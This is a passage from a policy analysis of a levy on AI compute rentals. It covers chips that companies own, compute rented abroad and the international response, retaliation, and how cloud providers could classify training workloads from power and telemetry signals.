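In practice the difference can be larger than any of these. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion loan to buy Google's TPUs for Anthropic's use. The chip company Broadcom promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest guaranteed portion costs 5.75% a year. Lenders without the guarantee, whom the borrower also repays last, wanted 8.5%. On the $10 billion cluster, a gap of 2.75 points would cost $165 million a year, nearly three times the charge at 2% and 57 times the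 charge at 0.1%. (Part of the gap comes from the order of repayment, so this is an upper limit on the value of a guarantee.)

Delay would also be expensive. Anthropic earned slightly more than $2 in revenue per dollar spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. At that ratio, a developer that waited a month for its $2.875 billion-a-year cluster would lose about $250 million, even after saving the month's rent. Five weeks of delay would wipe out five years of savings from avoiding a 2% levy. With a 0.1% levy, less than two days of delay would do so. Vaughan, in *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*, gives the same reason for Anthropic pressing its partners to finish sooner, and Parekh puts the gain from each month saved at $1.3 billion.

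Existing contracts are another obstacle. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, published by KSL, reports that Anthropic can't cancel most of the agreements behind its expansion. A new levy would therefore affect its choice mainly when it signs new agreements.

Few developers would build a data center to avoid a 0.1% levy, though a 2% levy might change a close decision. But a developer could avoid the levy without moving any chips by rewriting its rental contract as a purchase in installments. If the legal fees were $5 million, it would still save $9 million over five years at 0.1%. Even a very low levy therefore needs a rule for companies that supply their own computing.

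### Income that nobody earned

The obvious objection to deemed receipts is that the company never received them. It may be losing money, and the state would be taxing a sale the company made to itself. Lautz and colleagues add that a low rate on receipts can be a high rate on profit, and give examples in which a 4% tax could take 40% or even 200% of a company's net income. The example cluster has a deemed profit of $375 million, but interest at 5.75% would take $345 million of that, leaving $30 million. A 2% charge would cost $57.5 million, almost twice what remained, while a 0.1% charge would take about a tenth of it.

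This is a strong argument against a high rate but a weaker one against charging owners at all, because a loss-making developer that rents its chips also pays the levy. The levy is a charge on using accelerators, and the deemed amount is only an estimate of how much a company used them. Homeowners pay property tax on a similar basis, even though the homes they live in earn them no rent.

A better complaint concerns timing. A new cluster might earn $1 billion from customers in its first year, while it fills up, and $4 billion in its second. The operator would pay the levy on $2.875 billion the first year and $4 billion the second, which is $1.875 billion more than its total sales of $5 billion. That excess would cost it $1.9 million at a 0.1% levy or $37.5 million at 2%. The Senate staff are considering a limited credit for such cases.

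Lautz and colleagues also call the system complex and worry that it would catch anyone with a complicated financial connection to a data center. The white paper refers more narrowly to arrangements that amount to control, but it doesn't define control. It needs a definition for cases like Lake Mariner, a data center in New York State that will serve Anthropic. Google has promised to step in if the tenant, a cloud company called Fluidstack, stops paying rent, and could then pay the missing rent and take over the lease. Until that happens, Google doesn't run the site or use the chips. A sensible definition would be based on who uses the chips now, so a levy shouldn't add the site to Google's total.

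The complexity is manageable because companies already record their costs, and at a low levy rate the disputed items are hardly worth arguing over. Doubling the markup from 15% to 30% would raise the annual charge on the cluster by $375,000 at a rate of 0.1%. At 2%, the increase would be $7.5 million, which is enough to justify a legal dispute.

A levy on deemed receipts is more likely to undercharge owners than to overcharge them. For 200,000 B200s running all year, deemed receipts of $2.875 billion come to $1.64 an hour per chip, less than half the spring rental price. At 0.5%, a renter of the same chips would owe $32 million and the owner $14.4 million. Companies that design their own chips would owe even less for the same processing power. Nvidia's prices include a large profit, which Google doesn't pay on the design of its TPUs. If Google could get the same processing power for $5 billion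 instead of $10 billion, its deemed receipts would fall by 40%. To treat owners and renters alike, the law would need a much bigger markup or a different base.

### A use tax on chips

American states had the same problem with ordinary goods. Residents could avoid sales tax by buying from a seller in another state, so states created a use tax, which the buyer owes at the same rate. The tax also applies when a shop buys stock tax-free for resale and then uses an item itself. A cloud company that buys chips to rent out and then gives some to its own AI lab is in much the same position. Ramzanali puts sales and use taxes on data centers first on his list of options.

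For accelerators, the simplest version is a one-time charge on the purchase price of chips that the buyer keeps for itself. The rate has to be higher than a yearly levy's because the company pays only once. Five years of deemed receipts on the example cluster come to $14.4 billion, or 1.44 times what the equipment cost. A one-time charge of 0.144% would therefore raise as much as a yearly levy of 0.1%, and a one-time charge of 2.9% would match a yearly levy of 2%.

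A use tax is based on a real price, so it needs no markup. A handful of sellers, such as Nvidia and Broadcom, could add it to their invoices. But Google would pay less than an Nvidia customer for the same processing power, and revenue would rise and fall with chip purchases. The tax would also not cover chips that companies bought before the law took effect, including Google's 5 million H100 equivalents. Congress could charge for the remaining life of those chips, but then someone would have to value them.

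### A register of large clusters

A company that runs an open model on its own chips has no cloud provider to count its tokens. Irwin and colleagues encountered this problem when they designed their token tax. They recommend research into monitoring the hardware itself, and cite an earlier proposal for an international registry of advanced GPUs.

The United States has tried something similar. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to tell the government about any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, including where it was. About 50,000 H100s can reach that speed when running 8-bit operations. The requirement lapsed with the rest of the order.

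A register for a levy would list each site's owner, the users of its chips, the number of chips of each model, and the dates the chips entered and left service. The tax authority would charge a fixed amount per TPP-hour, so nobody would have to estimate a profit or value a TPU. The 200,000 B200s come to 63 trillion TPP-hours a year. A charge of 51 cents per million TPP-hours would raise $32 million, equal to 0.5% of the spring rent.

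Biden's threshold would be too high for this purpose, and a levy should count all of an owner's sites together. With the allowance of 580 billion TPP-hours a year, registration could begin at 66 million TPP, or roughly 1,800 B200s.

An owner could lie about its chips, but large clusters are hard to hide. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 200,000 accelerators draw 300 megawatts, and both the chip seller and the electricity company have records. As with hidden rent, a profitable company that hid its chips would also give up its tax deduction for them, worth $2.1 billion in this example, to avoid a levy of $32 million a year.

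The main danger is a leak, since a list of the largest clusters and their locations would interest thieves and foreign spies. The authority could store locations separately from the figures it uses for billing.

A register with a flat charge seems the best of the three remedies for chips that a company owns. It works best if renters also pay per TPP-hour, because a charge set as a percentage of rent would diverge from the flat charge whenever rents change.

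### A joint venture, a lease and a used cluster

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that outside investors own part of some of the data centers built for xAI, now part of SpaceX, and will own part of Meta's Hyperion. Joint ownership can keep a cluster under the white paper's thresholds. Suppose two developers each own half of a venture with a $10 billion cluster, and each uses exactly half of it. The venture is below $25 billion, and neither developer uses more than half. If they fund the venture as shareholders and it charges them nothing, it has no receipts, and it has no deemed receipts unless the rule on control applies. A use tax would avoid this problem because the venture would pay it when buying the chips. A register would also work if it recorded users as well as owners, so that half of the TPP-hours counted toward each developer's total.

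Anthropic's TPUs are a good test of a captive lease, in which the owner of the chips exists to serve a single customer. The company that took out the $34.5 billion loan was set up for this deal, and it buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Repaying the whole loan over that time at about 6% interest would take roughly $8.2 billion a year, so the rent can't be much lower. Deemed receipts, at a fifth of $34.5 billion plus 15%, would be $7.9 billion before running costs. This minimum hardly matters here, because the rent has to be high enough to repay outside lenders. An ordinary levy of 0.5% on the rent would raise about $41 million a year.

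A lease from a company's own subsidiary has no such discipline, so the minimum would be useful there. The other weak point is a contract labeled a lease that lets the customer keep the chips for a dollar at the end. This is really a purchase, so a levy on rent might miss it. A use tax would cover it, and under a register the user would pay either way.

Used chips are harder to assess. Suppose a neocloud goes bankrupt, and a developer buys its three-year-old cluster for $3 billion instead of the original $10 billion. If the developer writes off its own purchase price over five years, deemed receipts fall from $2.875 billion to $1.265 billion. That is reasonable when the price is genuine, since old chips earn less rent. But a group of companies could sell a cluster between subsidiaries at the same discount and cut its bill by 56% without moving any machines. For sales between related companies,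 the law should keep using the original cost.

A use tax could charge twice for the same years of use. At 0.72%, the one-time equivalent of a 0.5% levy, the neocloud would have paid $72 million for five years of use. The developer would owe another $21.6 million on buying the chips, although the first payment still covered the next two years. The tax can avoid this by exempting the sale of chips that are less than five years old if an earlier owner has paid.

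When chips on a register change hands, they move to the new owner's entry and the charge continues. The register's weakness is that the charge doesn't fall as chips lose value. At 51 cents per million TPP-hours, an H100 costs its owner 0.8 cents an hour, or 0.3% of October's rent. If the rent fell to $1 an hour, the same charge would be 0.8%.

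## Compute rented abroad

A national register of chips doesn't cover chips in other countries. A developer in California can rent accelerators in Malaysia from a company in Singapore and run the same training job there. Whether the developer owes a levy, and to which government, depends on how the law ties a rental to a country.

### Four links between a rental and a country

The law could go by where the chips stand, where the provider is based, where the customer or its parent company is based, or where the customer sells the model. Suppose the developer rents 10,000 accelerators in Malaysia for a month at $21.6 million and has already used up its threshold. It makes half its sales in the United States, 30% in Europe and 20% elsewhere. With a levy of 0.5%, it would owe:

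| Link | Who charges | Who sends the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips stand | Malaysia | The Singapore company | $108,000 |
| Where the provider is based | Singapore | The Singapore company | $108,000 |
| Where the customer's parent is based | United States | The developer, or the Singapore company if it registers with the IRS | $108,000 |
| Where the customer sells the model | Each country with buyers | The developer | $54,000 to the United States, $32,400 to European countries, $21,600 to others |

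It is hard to lie about where 10,000 chips are, but a levy based on their location would send the money to Malaysia, which has less reason than the United States to pay for tests of American models. A levy based on where the provider is registered would be the easiest to avoid, because the Singapore company could move its registered office to a country without the levy and keep running the same machines.

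The customer's parent is much harder to move. The developer could sign the contract through an Irish subsidiary, but the ownership test for customers would still attribute the rent to its Californian parent. The developer could also try to put a new foreign parent on top of the group, but since 2004 American tax law has treated such a parent as American if the old shareholders still own at least 80% of it.

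Irwin and colleagues prefer the last link, where people use the AI, for their token tax. A company then gains nothing by running its model in a low-tax country, and countries with no AI industry of their own get a share of the revenue. This link suits rented compute less well. A developer may train a model for months before it has anything to sell, so tax authorities would have to divide the rent by some other measure, such as last year's sales. Chicago has the same difficulty with counting logins, on a smaller scale.

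If countries choose different links, they may charge the same rental several times or not at all. If Malaysia charges for the chips, Singapore for the provider and the United States for the customer, three levies apply to the developer's rent, totaling $324,000. If Malaysia charges only Malaysian customers while Singapore and the United States charge only for chips within their borders, no country collects anything. Income taxes have the same problem, and the usual remedy is a credit. The customer's country charges the levy but subtracts whatever the host country has already collected on the same rental.

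The best rule for an American levy is probably to charge a rental if either the chips or the customer's parent company is in the United States. The levy would then cover both a French developer renting chips in Ohio and a Californian developer renting chips in Malaysia.

### How to collect from a seller abroad

Countries with a value-added tax (VAT) have dealt with imported services for decades. Their laws assign each sale a place of supply, the country where the law treats the service as sold. For sales to businesses, the European Union's general rule is that the place of supply is the customer's country. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that coordinates tax rules, recommends the same.

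Services connected with land are an exception and are taxed where the land lies. The Finnish tax authority argued that this exception covered a Finnish company that rented server cabinets in a data center to foreign customers, because the company was letting property. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it was not, provided that the customers had no exclusive right to a part of the building. Renting time on accelerators is even less like renting land, so European rules would treat the Californian developer's rental as taxable in the United States.

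Once the law has assigned the rental to the customer's country, that country has three ways to collect.

Under a reverse charge, the buyer accounts for the tax. The Singapore company sends an ordinary invoice for $21.6 million, and the developer calculates the $108,000 tax and reports it on its own American return. The IRS then deals only with a company it can audit. European governments have also used the reverse charge against fraud. In 2009, criminals were buying carbon permits abroad free of VAT, selling them at home with VAT added, and disappearing with the tax. Europol estimated the loss at €5 billion. The Netherlands and other countries responded by making the buyer account for the tax, so sellers no longer collected VAT that they could steal. Traders can resell compute, like carbon permits, many times a day without moving anything.

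A reverse charge would be harder to enforce for a levy than for VAT. A business buyer normally declares the VAT and deducts it on the same return, so reporting it costs nothing, whereas the developer would have to pay the $108,000. American use tax is a closer parallel, and Washington State's studies found that registered businesses fail to pay roughly a fifth to a quarter of the use tax they owe. Compliance should be higher for a levy on a few dozen large companies, because the IRS could audit all of them every year.

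The second method is to make foreign sellers register, charge the tax and file returns as domestic ones do. The EU's simplified online system lets a seller register once for all member countries. The OECD reported in 2018 that the system had brought in more than €3 billion in its first year and captured around 70% of the consumer sales it was meant to cover. That is a respectable result, given that most of the sellers could have ignored it. Those sales were of games, films and apps to consumers, whereas a compute levy would involve far fewer sellers and much larger invoices. The American government also has unusual leverage because it can regulate data centers abroad through the chips they hold, as the remote-access rule of November 2026 shows. It could make registration for the levy a condition of an export license.

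Under withholding, the buyer deducts the tax from its payment to the seller. The developer would pay the Singapore company $21,492,000 and send $108,000 to the IRS. But big contracts usually require the buyer to make up the difference. For the seller to receive its full $21.6 million, the price before withholding has to be $21.6 million ÷ 0.995, or $21,708,543, so the tax costs the developer $108,543.

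The United States already taxes one imported service, insurance, through the buyer's payment. Premiums paid to foreign insurers carry an excise tax of 1% or 4%, depending on the type of insurance, and whoever pays the premium normally remits the tax. In 2016, India introduced a 6% levy on online advertising, which Indian businesses deducted from their payments to foreign companies such as Google.

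Registration is the best way to collect the levy through large providers, which already have the billing software, and a reverse charge is best for everyone else. Withholding adds little when the customer is already liable, except as a threat to providers that refuse to give the authority any usage data.

### Malaysia, orbit and the Wyden tax

Senator Wyden's tax on data-center sales would apply only to data centers in the United States. The Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff write that foreign data centers serving the American market merit "further consideration". They suggest that any rule should account for the American lead in advanced data centers and how much non-tax barriers would keep companies from leaving.

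The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff are much firmer about data centers in space. Any services that an orbiting data center provides to American customers would be taxable. If the operator claimed that its satellite was a foreign asset, a withholding tax would apply to American taxpayers' payments for using it. SpaceX and Blue Origin have proposed millions of orbital data centers, according to Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel's top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026).

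If the Singapore company ran its 10,000 accelerators in orbit, the developer's payments would be taxable in the United States, but if it ran the same chips in Malaysia, the tax would be zero. This is because the staff go by the customer's location when the chips are in space and by the chips' location when they are on the ground. The simplest way to close the gap would be to apply the space rule everywhere. Space is the politically easier place to begin because there is no host government to object.

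### Trump's "tremendous tax"

At a White House news conference on November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened American companies that build data centers in other countries with "a tremendous tax". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he had not yet told his officials and did not say how the tax would work, which companies would owe it or when it would begin. His one example was a project in Finland, where Google had committed €13 billion in September. He had evidently commented on that investment before, since *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi* (Suopanki, 2026) quotes Finland's prime minister in mid-September as "not very worried" about Trump's remarks.

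Little has followed from Trump's remarks. Stan's *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (2026) reports that the White House repeated them in its summary of the briefing, but that none of its releases that day set out a policy. Two days after the briefing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that he had not spoken to the president about the tax. On December 4, Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) still described the details and timing as unsettled, and cited a Malaysian research firm that expects more clarity in 2027.

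Anyone designing a levy would have to fill the same gaps. Deutscher (2026), in *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*, points out that if the tax is only for AI data centers, it is unclear which would qualify. Amazon's foreign sites contain many accelerators but also do general work, and some sites are older than large language models. Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* (2026) adds that Trump did not say whether the tax would cover data centers that American companies only lease. Anthropic is to be the main long-term tenant of a site that an Australian company wants to build in Queensland. If only owners pay, Anthropic would owe nothing there, while Google would pay for its own buildings in Finland.

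Trump can't create a new tax without Congress, which Democrats will control from January. He could do more by himself with chip licenses. His tax would discourage a developer from escaping an American levy, but its purpose is to keep data centers at home, so it would raise money only to the extent that they went abroad anyway.

### How much compute would move

Whether a levy drives computing abroad depends on how the saving compares with the other costs of moving. The next table gives several of these in cents per hour for one B200, at the spring rent of $3.68. The electricity figures again assume 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator. The delay figure spreads the earlier loss of $250 million a month on 200,000 B200s over five years of use.

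| Difference between two sites | Cents per accelerator-hour |
|---|---|
| A levy of 0.1% | 0.4 |
| A levy of 0.5% | 1.8 |
| Electricity that costs 1 cent more per kilowatt-hour | 1.5 |
| Electricity that costs 5 cents more per kilowatt-hour | 7.5 |
| Opening one month later | 2.9 |

Industrial electricity costs about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in the cheapest American states and more than 20 cents in California, so companies already face much larger differences within the country. A license can easily take longer than a month, and Deutscher cites a report that at least two chipmakers suspended some shipments after the Commerce Department's new rules.

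Companies that build abroad generally give other reasons. In *Google bets $15B on Finland as nation's president explains why* (Curto, 2026), Finland's president attributed Google's investment to cybersecurity, clean energy and a growing AI industry. This is weak evidence, because a president promoting his country is unlikely to emphasize tax breaks. The difficulty of building in the United States is a more convincing reason. According to *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (ABC News, 2026), local opposition that blocks permits has become a bottleneck for the industry.

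Data rules and distance also keep some computing in place. Many customers want or need their data to stay in their own country. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued after Trump's threat that streaming, games and business software must run close to their users: "You can't support Helsinki from New Jersey" (quoted in IANS, *Microsoft defends overseas data centres after Trump threatens penalties*, 2026). That is true of fast video games, because light takes about 66 milliseconds to travel through fiber from Helsinki to New Jersey and back, and players notice delays of that size. But someone waiting ten seconds for a chatbot's answer would not notice, and a training run has no users. Smith accepted this distinction and said there was room to discuss keeping the training of the most advanced models in the United States. The computing that matters most to an evaluator is therefore the least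 tied to a location.

Kenanga Research, the Malaysian firm cited by Xinhua, estimated that about 36% of American hyperscalers' foreign capacity could relocate to the United States and that about 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity might be at risk. These are guesses about a tax that nobody has defined. Even so, if a "tremendous" tax could move only about a third of the hyperscalers' foreign capacity, a levy of half a percent should move very little.

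Taxes sometimes move data centers. In 2019, the Virginia legislature's audit commission estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using the state's sales-tax exemption for data-center equipment would have gone elsewhere without it. The exemption was worth 5.3% to 6% of the price of the equipment, seven or eight times as much as a 0.5% levy when both are expressed as a one-time charge. Leaving Virginia was also easier than leaving the country, because other American states have the same currency, courts and chip rules. Virginia's experience therefore suggests that a levy of several percent would cause many data centers to leave, but it doesn't predict this at 0.5%.

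### What happened to bitcoin miners

Bitcoin mining, in which operators of specialized chips compete to solve arithmetic puzzles for a reward, is the best-known case of computing leaving a country. In April 2021, China had 46% of the world's mining power, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The Chinese government began closing mines in May. The network's total computing power had roughly halved by early July but recovered fully by December. By August, the American share had risen from 17% to 35%, and Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18%.

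The miners moved fast because their machines were easy to relocate. A mining machine cost a few thousand dollars, fit in a crate and ran on a warehouse shelf with a modest internet connection. No customers cared where it was. Electricity was most of the running cost, so miners were used to moving for cheap power. By contrast, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour accounts for only 12 cents of the $3.68 hourly rent for a B200 chip. An AI cluster also needs liquid cooling, a fast internal network and, in many countries, an American license.

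China banned mining, which is much more severe than a levy of half a percent. Miners who stayed risked losing their whole business, but many stayed. China's reported share of mining fell to zero in July and August but was back at about 22% in September, apparently because miners had been using foreign internet addresses to hide their location.

The comparison understates AI's mobility in one respect. A miner had to ship machines, while a developer that rents can switch to an existing data center abroad when its contract ends and leave the old chips for another customer. Switching requires spare capacity abroad, which may not exist in a shortage but may in a surplus, as in late November 2026.

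Kazakhstan welcomed cryptocurrency miners but ran short of power within months. It cut them off from the grid in January 2022 and also put a special charge on their electricity. A country that becomes a tax haven for chips by exempting developers today similarly can't easily promise to keep the exemption for the life of a data center.

### Exempt countries and American retaliation

Still, small countries have good reasons to offer exemptions. Data centers and cloud services made up nearly 44% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, or $22.8 billion. A levy of $108,000 a month from one customer is trivial by comparison, so a government in Malaysia's position would gladly waive it to win the next project. Its neighbors would then have to match the offer.

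The largest developers also have a stronger incentive to avoid the levy than its percentage rate suggests. At 0.5%, Anthropic might owe $350 million a year, enough to hire many lawyers to move its contracts to an exempt country, which would cost much less than moving chips. And a developer choosing a site for 20 years may worry less about 0.5% than about how far Congress might raise the rate once a system for collecting it exists.

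A country that tries to charge American developers also has to consider how the American government will respond. Since 2019, several countries have introduced digital services taxes, typically 2% or 3% of the local revenue of large internet companies, most of which are American. Irwin and colleagues count American tariff threats against these taxes as a serious objection to their own proposal. In June 2025, Republicans in Congress also pursued Section 899, a provision that would have raised American taxes by as much as 15 percentage points on investors and companies from countries with "unfair" taxes, according to Axios' *Big tech tax counterpunch makes it in Senate Finance text* (2025). The House version applied to both "extraterritorial" and "discriminatory" taxes, according to Linklaters' *Senate Bill Delays "Unfair Foreign Taxes" Measure and Makes Key Changes*. Congress dropped the section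 later that month, after the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from parts of the global minimum tax.

The threats have worked in some countries. India abolished its 6% advertising levy in April 2025, during trade talks with the United States. Canada canceled its digital services tax that June, the day before the first payments were due, because Trump had broken off negotiations over it. Britain kept its 2% tax when it made a trade deal with Washington the same year. In August 2025, Trump also threatened to restrict exports of American chips to countries with digital taxes, a serious threat to any country that wants to fill its data centers with Nvidia's products.

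A foreign compute levy's exposure to American objections would depend on what ties the charge to the country imposing it. A charge on chips within that country's borders, at the same rate for local, American and Chinese customers, is hard to call extraterritorial. American officials could still call it discriminatory, since a threshold high enough to spare universities would leave mostly American companies paying. A charge based on where developers sell their models would closely resemble a digital services tax. For one country acting alone, the revenue would hardly justify a dispute. Britain's digital services tax raises roughly £800 million a year, while a share of a $100 million levy might bring in a few million, which the British Treasury could more easily find in the general budget.

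### An agreement among host countries

Irwin and colleagues propose countering the threat of retaliation with a "coalition of the willing", a group of countries that introduce the tax together. Their example is the EU, which passed its data protection law and its AI Act despite American opposition. Those laws are a weaker precedent than they appear because the EU adopted them by majority vote, but it needs unanimity for taxes. Its proposal for a common digital services tax failed in 2019 because a few members objected.

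A compute levy has one advantage over a digital tax because few countries host the chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's known AI supercomputing capacity and China 15%. An agreement would therefore involve few enough countries to negotiate, but the others could do little without the United States. If rentals are spread in the same way, countries other than the United States and China have about a tenth of the tax base, or $6 billion on the earlier middle estimate. They would need a rate of 1.7% to raise $100 million, and at that rate moving chips or contracts starts to look worthwhile.

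Under the agreement, the host country would have the first right to charge the levy. If it chose not to, the country of the customer's parent company would collect the full amount instead. With the United States in the agreement, Malaysia could no longer attract the Californian developer with an exemption, because the developer would then owe the same $108,000 to the IRS.

The global minimum tax on company profits uses a similar backstop. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that if one of them taxed a large multinational at less than 15%, others could collect the difference. But under American pressure, the participating countries agreed in January 2026 to exempt groups with American parents from the tax's main rules.

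Such an exemption would defeat the levy, because the five largest developers in Epoch AI's estimates all belong to American groups. But for the same reason, the United States doesn't need to wait for a treaty. Congress could charge every large developer with an American parent wherever it rents compute, and credit whatever the host country collects under a similar levy. Other countries could then join one at a time without a treaty, and with no American tax to retaliate against. Developers with Chinese parents would not pay unless they rented compute in a country with the levy.

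## Telling AI training from other work

So far the levy has applied to any large rental of accelerators, whatever the customer does with them. Many customers use them for work unrelated to frontier AI. Weather services simulate the atmosphere, drug companies simulate how molecules bind to proteins, and film studios render animated scenes. A bank may rent thousands of chips to run a model that another company trained and an evaluator has already tested. Since the levy pays for tests of the most capable models, these customers have a reasonable case for an exemption.

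Most cloud customers whose work isn't AI training will never reach a threshold of $100 million a year. To exempt those that do, somebody would have to classify workloads, which means inferring from technical and billing data what kind of job is running. The cloud provider would then have to verify what customers are running as well as keep records.

### Cases that are hard even with full information

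Some jobs would be hard to classify even if an inspector could read every line of the customer's code.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune an openly available model to summarize patient notes, which is AI training but not frontier AI. A frontier developer might use the same method to make its best model write better code, which would change the model that evaluators want to test.

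Developers also have models write text for later models to learn from, known as synthetic data. Chips do the same work when generating this text as when answering the public's questions. Whether the job counts as training depends on what the developer does with the text afterward, so no measurement at the time can settle it. The European Union requires developers to include synthetic data and fine-tuning when they estimate a model's training compute, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. But developers make that estimate knowing what the text was for, which a cloud provider doesn't know.

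Reinforcement learning, which developers use to make models better at reasoning, makes training even harder to distinguish from running a model. The model attempts many problems, a program grades the attempts, and an update makes the successful approaches more likely. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collected measurements in which generating the attempts took from 70% to more than 90% of the time. The survey's own smaller tests gave 49% and 58%. Developers generate the attempts with the same kind of software they use to serve the public. If the law taxed only the updates, a developer with $240 million of rent might attribute 85% of it, or $204 million, to running a model. The remaining $36 million would be below the threshold, and the developer's levy would fall from $700,000 to zero.

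One cluster can also alternate between training and answering users. In a text reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek described using all its serving machines to answer users during the day and moving some to research and training at night. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a data center where users' requests have priority and training jobs get the remaining chips, so the division changes constantly. A customer that rents whole machines usually does this scheduling itself, and the provider may have no record of it.

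The customers with the best case for an exemption increasingly train AI too. Many weather forecasts now come from neural networks, and drug companies train models on protein sequences, often using the same basic design as a chatbot. "AI training" is therefore too broad a category for a levy aimed at frontier models. Exempting particular subjects is also risky. A blanket exemption for drug discovery, for example, could cover some of the developers that evaluators worry about. President Biden's 2023 executive order had special reporting rules for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because such models might help someone make a weapon.

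### What the provider can see

Cloud providers normally can't read a customer's code or data, but they keep many other records. Heim and colleagues interviewed six compute providers, large and small, and found that the providers often collect technical data on customers' jobs to improve their services. The table lists the main signals, how a large training run typically appears in each, and other work that may look similar.

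| Signal | A large training run | Other work that may look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved | Tens of thousands, usually of one recent model | A popular chatbot |
| Network layout | One very fast network joining all the chips | A large physics simulation |
| Duration | Weeks or months with few breaks | A popular chatbot |
| Power draw | Rises and falls across the whole cluster, often about once a second | A simulation that advances in small time steps |
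| Utilization | High and fairly constant | Film rendering |
| Traffic between machines | Heavy, in regular patterns | A weather simulation |
| Traffic with the internet | Very little | Film rendering |

The first three signals come from the provider's bills and wiring, so customers can't easily falsify them. They are most useful for ruling things out. For example, a customer that rented 1,000 H100s for a week could have performed only about 1/400 of the 10^26 operations in Biden's reporting threshold, so it can't have trained a frontier model from scratch.

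Training produces a power signal because thousands of chips work in step. Each chip processes its share of the data, then all the chips exchange their results and update the model before the next round. They do less arithmetic during the exchange, so the whole cluster's power draw falls and then rises again. In the model used in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), it typically drops by about 30%, while *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters may shed 80% to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) expects smaller swings when a cluster is only running models, because user requests arrive at random and smaller groups of machines handle them. The swings from training can destabilize the electricity grid, so engineers are trying to dampen them. The signal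 may therefore weaken even where nobody is trying to hide training.

Two other possible signs are less useful for now. The first is the use of high-precision numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have trained large models at low precision, so checking for high precision could miss some training. The second sign is more direct, because training repeatedly changes the model's weights, the learned numbers stored in the chips' memory, while running a model does not. The report estimated that a way to monitor this could be ready within three years.

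### How accurate classifiers are

Several teams have measured how well software can recognize a job from such signals. Tang, Chen and colleagues published labeled records from a supercomputer and invited others to beat their results (*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, 2022). Rahman and Tajdari used the sensors in Nvidia's chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar measurements once a second (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around a chip's power cables (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Kimpson and colleagues simulated a single electricity meter for a whole data center.

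| Study | Data | What the classifier told apart | Result on undisguised work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 3,430 jobs, about a minute of each | 26 kinds of neural network, all in training | 93% accuracy |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine models of chip | Training and everything else | 97.6% accuracy on kinds of work it had not met before |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of one H200 | Training, running a model, and non-AI work | 97% accuracy |
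| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated five-minute power readings | A large training run and a large job running a model | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms |

The MIT result is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers ran the jobs themselves, so nobody had a reason to disguise one. Every job was AI training, so the challenge didn't test whether a classifier could tell training from other work. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022) raised the accuracy above 95% on the same data, and Heim and colleagues cite that figure as evidence that workload classification can work. The figure is weak evidence that a classifier can tell training from rendering, but it is relevant to a narrower exemption for science. The 26 kinds included graph networks, which chemists use to predict how molecules behave, so the classifier was in effect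 telling chemistry models from language models. However, only 131 of the jobs used graph networks, and many newer biology models have the same design as language models.

Rahman and Tajdari's study comes closest to testing what a levy would require, which is telling training from all other work. Over all their runs, including 421 they had disguised, the classifier was 98.2% accurate and mistook 3.06% of other work for training. When they left one model of chip out of its training data, it was still at least 99.4% accurate on that chip. But only 185 of the runs involved neither training nor running a model, including 65 of scientific computing, 36 of rendering or video processing, and 34 of idle chips. The largest machines tested had eight accelerators, whereas a frontier training run uses tens of thousands.

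Gargiulo and Kulp tested their classifier on AI models left out of its training data. The most useful signal was the update at the end of each training step, when the chip mostly moves data through memory and draws less power. Their 25 non-AI workloads are reasonably varied, but all the recordings came from a single chip.

A meter like the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated would be the easiest to install, since it needs only two readings a second and no access to the chips. But the evidence for it is the least direct, because the data are synthetic and the researchers had to invent their own model of how a data center's power varies when it serves users. They also warn that the method detects a regular cycle, which other programs can share. One example they give is running a model in bulk to evaluate it, so an evaluator's own tests might register as training. Weather simulations also alternate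 between computing and exchanging data, though none of these studies tried one on a large cluster.

Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that researchers had mostly generated their own test jobs, on a few hardware configurations, and that real customers' jobs would be more varied. The newer studies have the same limitation. The signals will also change as developers adopt new chips and training methods, so a classifier would need regular retraining.

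Customers can disguise their workloads, which makes classifiers less accurate. This is less of a problem for a small levy, because disguises usually waste computing. Those that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by at least 28%. A developer paying $240 million in rent would need over $90 million of extra chip time to make up for that, and would save $700,000 in levy. By contrast, a developer could lie about a job on a form at no cost.

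### Finding 200 training runs among 10,000 jobs

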